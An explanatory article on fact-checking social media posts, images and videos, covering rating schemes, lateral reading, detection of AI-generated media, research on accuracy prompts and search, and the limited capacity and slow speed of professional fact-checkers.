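# Checking online articles, images and videos at scale, and when automated warnings help or overreach

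## What it means to check a post

Fact-checking means comparing a public statement with evidence and publishing the result. On social media, it usually begins after a post has started to circulate, and it covers photographs, video and audio as well as text. Professional fact-checkers, volunteers and ordinary readers all do this work, and AI systems do a growing share of it. The first step for all of them is to identify exactly what in the post they are checking.

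Checking a post means checking its claims, which are statements that evidence could show to be true or false. One post may contain several claims, and some may be implicit. On 5 October 2026 an account on X posted a clip of a large ship disappearing under a wave, with a remark about people crossing that ocean with medieval technology. Hardly anything in the remark is testable. The post's main claim, that the clip is a recording of a real ship, is implicit. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined and rejected that claim.

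A fact-check is a published finding on a claim, with the evidence for it. Most carry a verdict, such as true, false, misleading or unproven. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, offers its partner fact-checkers six ratings: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True. The partnership no longer covers the United States, and in September 2026 Meta began testing a replacement in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta's definitions of the ratings are still a useful guide to the distinctions that checkers draw.

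A fact-checker's verdict applies to a claim as it was worded. Meta's software copies a fact-checker's notice onto identical or nearly identical posts, but the company generally doesn't add it to posts that make a similar claim in different words. Meta's *How fact-checking works* explains that small differences in phrasing can change whether a claim is true.

### Kinds of misleading content

*Understanding Information disorder*, by the verification group First Draft, recounts that Claire Wardle's list of seven types, which the group published in February 2017, was an attempt to move people away from the phrase "fake news". Media Helping Media's version lists satire that may fool people, misleading framing, headlines or captions that do not match the content, genuine material in a false context, manipulated material, impersonated sources and outright fabrication. These types describe what somebody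 did to the material, but a checker also has to decide how well the evidence supports each claim.

A claim is false when the evidence contradicts it. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* gives fake quotes and reports of a natural disaster that never happened as examples. Smaller errors, such as a wrong attendance figure for a real event, count as Partly false, and so does a list that mixes true and false claims.

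Other posts mislead without containing a false sentence. In *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news*, Tom Phillips, then editor of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, described viral lists of vaccine side effects. The side effects were real, but the lists omitted how rare they were. Phillips was reluctant to call such a post true, but he also thought "mixture", the rating available at the time, described it poorly. Meta now uses the term Missing context for content that implies a false claim without stating it. An unaltered clip of a crowd chanting that its protest is peaceful would qualify if the longer recording shows the same crowd starting the violence.

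Material is out of context when it is genuine but comes from another time, place or event. For example, a photograph of an undamaged town taken before a storm is misleading as proof that the storm did no harm. Meta files this under False rather than Missing context, which makes sense because the claim that the photograph shows the town after the storm is false, even though the photograph is genuine.

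Some claims are unproven because the available evidence does not settle them. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how news organisations studied the same bystander footage after the October 2023 explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City and reached conflicting conclusions. None of Meta's six ratings is for unproven claims, so a fact-checker who uses them has to leave such a claim unrated or stretch another rating to cover it.

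Satire and opinion are not attempts to report facts, but both can be hard to distinguish from factual claims. *The Age of Information Disorder* describes how people reshare a joke until those who see it no longer know it was one, and Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) acknowledged that some publishers label invented stories "satire" as cover. Meta therefore keeps a Satire rating for pieces that a reasonable user would not immediately recognise as satirical. Opinion is normally outside the fact-checkers' remit, but Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* leaves them to judge whether a writer is passing off false information as opinion. For example, "This policy is a disgrace" can't be checked, but adding "because it doubled unemployment" introduces a claim that can.

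### Why "made with AI" and "false" are different findings

Whether an AI model produced a file is a separate question from whether a post's claims are false. A post can be accurate even if it includes AI-generated material, and false even if it includes none.

Flash floods and mudslides in Nepal killed at least 616 people in August 2026, and misattributed clips of the disaster were circulating within hours. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that fact-checkers found the fabrications were not mostly AI-generated. During floods in the Indian state of Assam that summer, a video said to show victims' bodies was actually a scene staged by an Instagram creator. No AI was involved, so even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged it.

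An AI-generated picture can illustrate a true statement, or deceive nobody because its maker labelled it. Meta's Altered rating covers edited or synthetic media that could mislead people about something with no basis in fact. It exempts media whose makers clearly disclose the use of AI, although fact-checkers may still rate a separate false claim in the same post. According to TechSpot, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, had criticised the company's earlier rules for focusing on whether someone had used AI instead of whether the content was deceptive.

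### Checking an article

For text, the main skill is finding out who is behind it and what others know about the subject. Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017) describes a study in which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the largest professional body in its field, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small advocacy group that calls homosexuality a harmful lifestyle choice. The fact-checkers easily identified the advocacy group's position. Most historians thought both sites were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly preferred the advocacy group's site.

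The difference lay in where people looked. Historians and students read vertically. They stayed on the page and judged it by its logo, references and nonprofit web address, which anyone can imitate. Fact-checkers read laterally. They glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs to see what other sources said about the organisation. They also scanned a page of search results before clicking any. The sample was small and the researchers picked it for expertise, so it cannot show how common either habit is. It does show that intelligence and research training don't make up for staying on the page.

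Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, turned lateral reading into a routine for students, which he set out in *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019). The letters stand for four moves:

- **Stop.** Before reading or sharing, ask whether you know the source and its reputation. Stop again if the search starts to wander from its purpose.
- **Investigate the source.** Spend about a minute on who published the piece, what they know and what they want.
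- **Find better coverage.** If the claim matters more than the page it came on, leave the page and look for trusted reporting or an expert consensus.
- **Trace** claims, quotes and media to their original context, to see whether the version in front of you represents it fairly.

Caulfield now doubts that readers should begin with the source. In his draft revision, *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he observes that the account that brings a claim to a reader is usually only "the mailman", with no authority on the claim itself. He had led a team that counted views on Twitter over three days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Six major news organisations drew 112 million views on the subject, while seven accounts with no traditional web presence, nearly all of them sharing unsourced material, drew 1.6 billion. The count covers one event on one platform, but it supports his advice to go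 straight to the claim. The draft, which he has not tested in a classroom, has the reader give the claim to an AI chatbot, ask for evidence and better sources, and then open those sources to check whether the chatbot represented them accurately.

### Checking an image

To check a photograph, a checker first tries to trace it to its source. A reverse image search takes a picture instead of words and returns matching pictures, and the checker looks for the earliest copy. If that copy is older than the event in the caption, the photograph can't show that event. Finding no older copy proves little, since the picture may be new or the search engine may never have indexed the original.

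The earliest copy often supplies the place and date as well. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) gives the example of a picture that appears to show the wrestler and actor John Cena out in public in a red floral dress. An AI agent that Caulfield built traced it to a press photograph taken on a film set in Melbourne in February 2023, in which Cena wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. Somebody had added the dress to this photograph, and the paper in Cena's hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on the wall match in both versions.

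When checkers can't find the original, they have to work from details in the frame. They can identify a location by comparing signs, buildings and terrain with maps and satellite images, and they can use objects to work out a date. Another picture in Caulfield's set supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The shelf behind them held copies of the game's Xbox edition, which the publisher had announced for June 2005. Gomez had also said in a 2011 interview that she had known Bieber for about two years.

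The last step is to look for provenance data, which is information attached to a file about how someone made or edited it, including hidden watermarks. This step has become more necessary. Henk van Ess, a verification expert whom Abu-Fadel quotes, describes "hybrid" images that are authentic except for one altered detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Such an image can pass every test of place and date. Van Ess thinks a checker who relies only on detective work or only on a detector will probably fail.

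### Checking a video

To check a video, the checker extracts several stills, searches for each, and compares the results with news reports, because an editor may have joined footage from different events. Borkotoky describes how fact-checkers dealt with a clip of an elephant pulling a drowning man to safety, supposedly in Nepal. They first found that no news outlet had reported such a rescue, and then that the clip had been online since 9 August, more than two weeks before the disaster. The claim about Nepal had therefore already failed when they used a detection tool, which classed the clip as AI-generated.

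Lead Stories checked the sinking ship clip with AI detectors first. One rated the clip 81.1% likely to be AI-generated, and another rated its thumbnail image 99% likely. A reverse image search then found a copy from March 2026 on Instagram, labelled as AI. This older copy helps because it does not depend on the detectors being right. Its caption mentions millions of earlier views, so it is not the original, and the maker remains unknown.

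Sound needs its own check, since anyone can lay a new soundtrack over genuine pictures. In March 2025 a Facebook user reshared footage of a protest in Serbia as a rally in the Netherlands for Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, somebody had added captions, chants of Duterte's name and a Filipino protest song. The checker also looks for the full recording and compares it with the clip, because slowing a clip can make a speaker sound impaired and removing the word "not" reverses a promise.

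### A worked example: Kennedy's back brace

Caulfield's November 2026 article describes a post about John F. Kennedy, one of 82 that he ran through his agent overnight. The picture showed the president indoors at a dressing table while someone fastened a back brace around him, and the text said the brace caused his death. The post makes three claims: that the picture is a photograph of Kennedy, that he wore such a brace, and that it killed him.

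Caulfield checked the picture for SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google and its partners put into the output of their AI tools, and found it. Somebody had used AI to make or edit the image, but the watermark does not show which part AI made or changed. A completely invented scene could carry the watermark, and perhaps so could an old photograph that someone had only sharpened with an AI tool.

The brace itself was real. RR Auction's *President John F. Kennedy's Personally Worn Back Brace* records the sale of one for $31,710, with a notarised letter tracing it through the family's doctor to the president's mother. An auction house stands to gain from such a story, but *John F. Kennedy's back* (2017), a review of the president's medical history by the physicians T. Glenn Pait and Justin Dowdy, provides independent support.

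The same review argues that Kennedy might have survived the first bullet, and that without the brace he might have crumpled forward out of the line of fire. It says the stiff brace instead returned him upright, where the second shot hit him in the head. Pait and Dowdy put this quite firmly in the passage that Health Imaging quotes. Yet they concluded that there is no way to know, according to Popular Science's *Why doctors are still studying JFK’s chronic back pain*, and Dowdy told CBS News, in *JFK's secret struggle with back pain*, only that the brace may have played a role. The claim is unproven, and it is also overstated, because even on this theory a bullet killed Kennedy and the brace contributed.

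No single label fits that post. "False" would lead many readers to conclude that Kennedy never wore a brace. "Altered" is meant for media that mislead about something with no basis in fact, but Kennedy did wear a brace. "Partly false" applies to posts that contain a false claim, and the claim about his death is disputed. "Made with AI" is roughly right about the picture but doesn't address the rest of the post. Two or three sentences of plain text could cover everything.

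### Responses in order of force

A context note is a short, sourced explanation of what is wrong with a post or missing from it. The note appears under the post. It is the mildest of the usual responses, because readers still see the post and can weigh the explanation for themselves. The best-known version is X's Community Notes, in which contributors propose and rate the notes.

A warning label goes further by marking a post as false or misleading, or possibly so, which gives readers a judgement before they have seen any argument. A click-through screen adds an obstacle by covering the post, or interrupting someone about to share it, until the user chooses to continue. Meta uses a pop-up of this kind, with links to the fact-checkers' articles, when people try to share content that fact-checkers have rated.

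Reduced distribution means the platform shows a post to fewer people without removing it. Readers cannot weigh a decision they never see, so this is a more serious step than any notice. Meta sharply reduces the reach of posts rated False or Altered, and reduces it less for posts rated Partly false. For posts rated Missing context, it generally adds a label and leaves the reach alone, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content can also stop being recommended and lose advertising income. Meta may temporarily lower a post in the feed because it predicts the post is misinformation, before any fact-checker has looked at it.

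Removal is the most forceful response, and Meta reserves it for misinformation that contributes to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm. The Oversight Board applied that threshold to an AI-generated video about the 2025 Israel-Iran conflict. It found that the video could mislead the public at a critical time and should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, but did not qualify for removal. Some members argued in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* that such content should also be demoted or excluded from recommendations. The video still came down, because Meta investigated the accounts behind the page that posted it, at the Board's prompting, and removed the whole page for inauthentic behaviour.

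## Why readers seldom check before they share

The simplest answer to false posts is to ask readers to check claims before sharing them. If readers did this and shared only the true ones, few falsehoods would spread far, and platforms would have little reason to label or hide anything. This works only if readers have the time and the will to check, and if checking brings them closer to the truth.

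### Time

Suppose a reader sees 200 posts a day and a check takes three minutes, which is enough to search for a claim and open a couple of results but rarely enough to work out where a photograph was taken. Checking everything would take ten hours a day. If half the posts are jokes, holiday pictures and other things that need no check, the rest would still take five hours. At one minute each, roughly what Caulfield's SIFT routine allows for looking into a source, checking all 200 would take three hours and twenty minutes.

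Readers are advised to check only the posts they are about to share. Someone who sees 200 posts a day and shares five would need 15 minutes, at three minutes per post. That is much longer than the few seconds sharing takes, but it is possible. Lack of time therefore explains why nobody checks a whole feed, but not why people share posts unchecked. Checking only what they share also leaves the other 195 posts unchecked, and a reader can believe a false post without sharing it.

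### Willingness to check

About 75% of link shares on Facebook came from people who had not clicked the link first, according to *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 35 million links posted publicly between 2017 and 2020. The sample covered links that users in the United States had shared more than 100 times, according to Penn State, where Sundar works. Unopened shares totalled about 80 billion over the four years, according to *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, published by a co-author's university, the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

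Meta's partner fact-checkers had rated 2,969 of the links false, and users shared those more than 41 million times without opening them. That is only about one in 2,000 unopened shares, but fact-checkers rate few links, so the true proportion of false ones must be higher. Conservative users accounted for 77% of the unopened shares of false links and liberal users for 14%. The researchers think this is probably because most of the false links came from conservative sites. Users on both sides were more likely to share an article without opening it when its politics matched their own.

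Someone who shares a link without opening it may have read the article elsewhere or searched for the headline in another tab, as a professional fact-checker might. The researchers couldn't tell, because Facebook supplied totals for each link rather than records of what individuals did. Still, it seems unlikely that careful checking in other tabs explains three-quarters of all shares. Most of these people were probably reacting to a headline and a short summary. Even people who open a link may not check it, as the Stanford students who stayed on the advocacy group's page showed.

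Sundar thinks people face too much information to stop and think, and may assume that whoever posted the link has already vetted it, but neither idea can be tested with click counts.

In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) made checking almost effortless. They asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Some participants could press a button to reveal the right answer on up to nine items. They used it on about 40% of the items, or roughly seven of their nine chances. A bonus of 20 cents for each correct judgement did not make them use it more, and raising the bonus to a dollar in a follow-up made no significant difference.

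The researchers conclude that money does not encourage checking. The limit of nine makes this less certain, because participants without a bonus already used most of their allowance and had little room to check more. The experiment gives better evidence about what discourages checking. Participants were less likely to press the button when they already knew of a story or thought it easy to judge. In a follow-up experiment, making people familiar with a story beforehand reduced checking by 15%. This matters for viral falsehoods, which many readers have already seen by the time they consider sharing them.

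Participants with the button judged 72% of the items correctly, compared with 54% of those without it. They would have scored almost exactly the same by accepting the answer on the seven items they looked up and judging the other eleven no better than the group without the button. The button, which readers don't have outside an experiment, gave people reliable answers, but there's no sign that it improved their judgement of anything else.

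### Reminding people to think about accuracy

Some people may share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy at that moment. Researchers have tested this with accuracy prompts, short messages or questions that remind users to consider whether what they see is accurate. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control groups.

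Other researchers doubted that accuracy prompts worked on American conservatives, so critics and supporters analysed the evidence together. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues ran the data through 70 statistical models. In every one, prompts improved sharing discernment (how much more people share true items than false ones). But in an experiment reported in *Self-certification*, a prompt had no effect on discernment, while a media-literacy intervention improved it.

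In much of this research, participants say what they would share, and they know they are in a study. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* describes a somewhat more realistic test, in which 1,524 Americans scrolled through a simulated feed and could like or share posts. An accuracy prompt reduced the sharing of false news by 8.8% but had no detectable effect on liking.

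The effects are smaller on real platforms. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report an experiment that Meta's researchers ran on 33 million Facebook users. The accuracy prompts appeared in place of ordinary advertisements, about three times in three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first prompt reduced the number who did so again in the following hour by 2.6%, or about six fewer sharers for every 10,000 such people. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks.

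A second experiment, on Twitter, showed users about three prompts a day for at least eight days. The prompts made active users who had recently shared low-quality content 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share it. The effect may have lasted longer because the prompts were more frequent, but the two experiments also differed in platform, users and definition of misinformation.

Prompts are easy to add, and a reduction of a few percent across millions of users is worth having. The experiments also suggest that inattention accounts for some sharing. But a prompt doesn't make anyone look anything up. As Lin, Pennycook and colleagues point out, it reduces sharing only to the extent that people already think the content is inaccurate. Someone who believes a false post will think about its accuracy and still share it.

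### When searching makes matters worse

Platforms, charities and government agencies have run campaigns urging people to search online when a story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice in five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day the researchers selected popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Published fact-checks rarely exist so soon, so they hired professional fact-checkers and took their most common rating of each article as the verdict.

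Participants then judged whether each article's central claim was true. In the first and last experiments, the researchers asked only some people to search and compared their ratings with everyone else's. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Articles and timing | False or misleading articles | True articles |
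|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New articles, within two days | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | New articles, within two days | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Articles from experiment 2, at least three months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | New articles about Covid-19, within three days | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | New articles, within three days, using Google | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching online made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. In the first, the proportion who believed them rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to false. In the third, waiting for fact-checks and better reporting to appear did not help.

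As the last column shows, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the first and fifth experiments, it raised belief in true articles slightly more than in false ones, so participants became more trusting overall but no worse at telling true from false. In the three experiments that compared people's answers before and after searching, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, so people became worse at telling them apart. Belief in true articles rose most when they came from low-quality sites, perhaps because readers who did not trust the site found the same story elsewhere.

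Aslett and colleagues attribute the rise in false belief to data voids, which are topics or phrases for which search engines can find little reliable material. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. Among people looking up a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those looking up a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results contained a sizeable share of unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe the false articles than people who had not searched.

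The wording of a search affects its results. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of those queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The gap remained large after the researchers discounted the original article. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" and that Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause widespread hunger that winter. Unreliable sources appeared in the results for 63% of queries that included "engineered", but for none that used "famine" without it. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase "engineered famine", so searching for it led people to sites that repeated the claim.

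This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not prove it. The researchers randomly assigned people to search, not to receive good or bad results, and people who paste headlines may differ from others in ways that also affect what they believe. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 765 queries about misleading articles from the fifth experiment and found a similar pattern. People who rejected an article had made more queries, 1.8 on average compared with 1.5, and had borrowed fewer words from its headline. Later queries in a session also tended to return better sources. This may partly be because people who were already suspicious searched harder.

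A more basic weakness of the original experiments is that the fact-checkers often disagreed about the articles. Their agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect was still in the same direction, but on the main measure it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they reanalysed. The finding is therefore less secure than five positive results in a row suggest. It also predates the AI summaries that now answer many searches, and asking a chatbot to verify a claim is a different kind of check.

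Other research on searching is more favorable. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites a study by Tu in which people who examined related information online judged headlines more accurately than people who did not. It also notes that searches help when most of the results are accurate, so these findings are compatible with the less favorable ones.

The advice to "search before you share" is therefore incomplete. The evidence favours describing the claim in one's own neutral words, trying more than one query, and looking at who runs the sites that appear to confirm it. However, Elsweiler and colleagues found that adding search tips to an interface had little effect, although people who read through the list of results seemed to write better queries afterwards.

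### Telling AI images and videos from real ones

A reader who sees nothing odd about a picture has little reason to check it. Recent experiments suggest that looking closely is a poor way to tell whether an image or video is AI-generated.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to distinguish photographs from pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved little over repeated attempts. They took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, probably longer than most people spend on a picture in a feed. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so the result applies to good fakes rather than to all AI-generated images.

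People did slightly better with video in a test by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*. The 87 participants watched 36 short clips, half of them real, and classified 60% correctly. The average conceals large differences between methods:

- They recognised 79% of clips in which a model had animated a still image.
- They recognised 49% of clips in which a model had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame.
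- They recognised 43% of clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description, which means they took most of these for real.
- They correctly accepted 64% of the real clips, but only about 48% of the real clips of natural environments.

In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants called about 47% of all clips AI-generated, when the correct figure was 50%. These averages do not support the paper's description of a general bias towards assuming that clips are AI-generated. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found the opposite bias, towards accepting material as authentic. The results for natural scenes do show that people can wrongly reject genuine footage, which could include evidence of a real flood or fire.

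These tests are small, but *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries with similar results. People often did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at telling whether images, audio and text were AI-generated. The tests by Pavão and by Sarfraz and colleagues also used generators that are at least a year old, and the output of newer ones is unlikely to be easier to spot.

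The tests were easier than everyday use in some ways and harder in others. Participants knew that some of the material was artificial, and in the video test they could replay each clip as often as they liked. But they watched without sound and had no caption, comments or account name to go on. Groups may do better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious material together. Its title suggests that any advantage may be temporary.

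The British public seems aware that fakes are hard to spot. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), carried out at the end of March, only 3% of UK adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated, and the same proportion felt very confident about distinguishing genuine from fake political information online. The poll measures confidence rather than skill, so it doesn't show that the other 97% can't tell the difference. But their low confidence looks justified, because people in a test accepted most of the best fakes.

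### What training can add

People can learn to check better. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, reviewed 80 experiments on media literacy, the skills of finding, understanding and judging information. The experiments included conventional lessons and games in which players act as producers of misinformation. Most improved people's ability to detect misinformation. Effects on attitudes were inconsistent, partly because a false claim can keep influencing people who know it is false.

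The review recorded whether each effect was statistically significant and in which direction, but not how large it was, so many of the successes may be small. Only 15% of the experiments took place in the field, while more than 80% ran online, where participants usually have fewer distractions and know that someone wants a considered answer. *Combating misinformation*, which compared nine interventions on 33,233 Americans under identical conditions, gives firmer evidence that several approaches work. Many kinds of intervention improved people's discernment in both what they believed and what they shared. *Countermeasures to misinformation* (Gopalan, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of about 400 studies, is more cautious. It found that media-literacy programmes "show some promise" but have mostly worked only against misinformation online.

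Lateral reading is the fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to see what others say about it, and lessons in it are the most direct response to the search experiments. Aslett and colleagues gave participants limited guidance on searching, while a proper course also teaches students how to choose among the results, which is where many participants seem to have gone wrong. The experiments therefore do not show that lateral reading fails, and Aslett and colleagues call it an interesting step that deserves further testing.

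Training can also be measured by its effect on belief in true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that people already tend to be too sceptical of true headlines, especially those shown with an image or in the format of a social media post. A lesson that taught only suspicion would raise people's scores on false items but make them doubt true ones even more. Discernment is the better measure because it counts both believing false news and doubting true news as errors.

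There is little evidence on whether gains last, and none of the results described here covers more than three weeks. In one study of health information covered by *An integrative systematic review on interventions to improve layperson's ability*, an accuracy prompt still improved people's sharing intentions after three days. In another, people who recalled what they knew about a topic before searching spent nearly 50% more time evaluating the search results, and the effect was still significant after three weeks. Teaching people to reason from expert consensus, however, did not significantly improve the accuracy of their beliefs over one to three weeks.

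## Why professional fact-checkers cannot cover the volume

If readers rarely check claims themselves, professional fact-checkers could do it for them. Whether that works depends on how many claims worth checking appear each day, how many of them fact-checkers can finish, and how long each check takes. Suppose 100 such claims appear daily and a country's fact-checkers complete five. Most of the other 95 would never be checked, because fact-checkers don't go back to old rumours. Ten times as many staff would bring coverage up to half, but each check might still take about as long, because fact-checkers often have to wait for a hospital or a police force to reply.

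### How many fact-checkers there are

Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026 for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a Duke University centre that has tracked the field since 2014. They work in 116 countries and 70 languages. The total rose from about 180 at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024 and has fallen since. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing. The United States went from 65 projects to 61 over the year, and The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years.

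The number of fact-checking projects has fallen only 6% from its peak, but that count treats a two-person website and a large newsroom as equals, so it is a poor measure of how much checking they can do. In February 2026, the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed the organisations that have signed its code of principles for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, and 141 of them, in 71 countries, replied. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and more than a third had five or fewer. During 2025, 38% cut full-time staff and 23% added some.

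Most of these organisations also have little money. Nearly three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 45% reported that their revenue fell in 2025. Two-thirds called themselves financially vulnerable, and another 9% said they were in crisis, defined in the survey as an immediate emergency such as trouble meeting payroll. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 45.5% of their revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025, the year Meta ended the programme in the United States. Among organisations that reported how much they received from Meta, 38% still depended on it for more than half their income.

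Replacing that money is difficult because almost nobody pays to read a fact-check. About 96% of the organisations have no paywall on any of their checks. In *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026), Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, says that fact-checkers have seen themselves as providing a public good, and that public goods struggle to attract stable funding. He suggested selling services to businesses, such as monitoring misinformation for insurers. That might keep an organisation open, but it would leave staff less time to check what is spreading on Facebook.

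The cuts may already be affecting coverage. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, fewer organisations worked on each subject than the year before, and the share covering climate science fell from 75% to 56%. The network says it is unclear whether this is because teams shrank or because organisations chose to narrow their scope. The survey also probably understates the losses, since an organisation that closed in 2025 was unlikely to fill in a questionnaire in 2026. Although 62% said their audience had grown, a bigger audience makes each check more useful without increasing the number of checks.

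The British charity Full Fact published more than 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or about two a day. If all 437 projects in the census matched that, they would produce roughly 900 a day, spread over 70 languages. The true number is probably lower because so many teams are tiny, and several teams often check the same claim. By comparison, researchers who followed the 2022 midterm elections in the United States collected 446 million Twitter posts in under three months, or about five million a day on one subject and one platform. Most of those posts needed no separate check, but even a tiny fraction of them would have exceeded 900 a day.

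### What one election took

For the 2024 general election in Britain, Full Fact's AI tools analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts, containing more than 136 million words. Staff carried out over 450 hours of monitoring. This work produced about 217 verdicts on claims or repeated claims, along with more than 150 pieces of website and video content.

That is one verdict for about every 660 items. Many items contain no checkable claim, many repeat one another, and much of what politicians say is true, so the other 659 were not all misses by Full Fact. The software looked for the few claims worth a fact-checker's time. People could not have done this themselves, because one person reading 240 words a minute would have needed more than 9,000 hours to read everything.

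The number of verdicts is a better measure of what the staff could handle. They reached roughly five a day over the campaign's six or so weeks. Monitoring alone took about two hours per verdict, not counting the time to research the claim, write up the evidence and have an editor review it. Software that reads ten times as many articles would give the same staff a longer list to choose from, but it would not by itself help them reach more verdicts.

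### The four-day delay

Researchers and campaigners often say that fact-checks arrive four days late. For example, Laprevotte (2026) writes in *Needs More Ratings* that the median professional fact-check in the 2022 midterms came four days after a misinformation narrative first appeared. The figure comes from *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024).

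One study started with 135 narratives that a group of academic organisations had identified during an election campaign, each built around one false, misleading or uncorroborated claim about the election. Most earlier studies had started with claims that somebody had already fact-checked, so they could not show what fact-checkers missed. Two of the researchers independently searched Google for fact-checks of each narrative and found 164, covering 63 of the 135 narratives.

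For the 63 narratives that were fact-checked, the median gap between the first post on Twitter and the first fact-check was four days. In 32% of cases, it was more than a week. The four-day median excludes the other 72 narratives, more than half the total, which had no fact-check.

The four-day delay is counted from the earliest post, which is harsh on fact-checkers, since they have no reason to act on a rumour that only 20 people have seen. But the researchers also measured the delay from each narrative's busiest period on Twitter, and the median was still three days. By the time of the typical first fact-check, 79% of the posts had already appeared. Interest was already fading by then, so the decline can't be attributed to the fact-check.

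Popularity had surprisingly little to do with which narratives fact-checkers chose.

| Narratives in the 2022 midterms | Fact-checked | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 135 | 47% |
| Unusually many posts in the first 24 hours | 14 | 26 | 54% |
| Unusually many accounts with large followings involved | 23 | 38 | 61% |
| Suspicious-looking voting results | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| People prevented from voting | 6 | 32 | 19% |

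Wack and colleagues think fact-checkers favoured claims that were easy to disprove. Anyone can compare an allegedly impossible election result with the published figures, but checking a voter's claim that officials turned her away requires finding her, the polling station and perhaps a witness. Fact-checkers covered 52% of right-leaning narratives but only 21% of left-leaning ones, and the type of claim explained much of this gap. After accounting for the narratives' content, the researchers found limited evidence that partisanship had influenced which ones were checked.

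Few people who discussed the narratives shared fact-checks of them. Posts linking to a fact-check made up 1.2% of the conversation about the 63 narratives that had been fact-checked. About 4% of left-leaning users and 0.3% of right-leaning users shared a fact-check. These figures measure only sharing, and other users may have read a fact-check without posting a link to it.

The study probably undercounts fact-checks somewhat. The researchers counted only articles that appeared in the first ten Google results, used the term "fact-check" and came from outlets that a ratings site considered unbiased and highly credible. They did not count ordinary news reports that debunked a rumour. On the other hand, coverage could easily be worse in other countries and on other subjects, because the United States has the most fact-checking organisations and they give elections more attention than most subjects.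 The data also predate the wide use of AI by fact-checkers, so a four-day delay may no longer be typical. Context notes on X are also delayed, appearing on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte.

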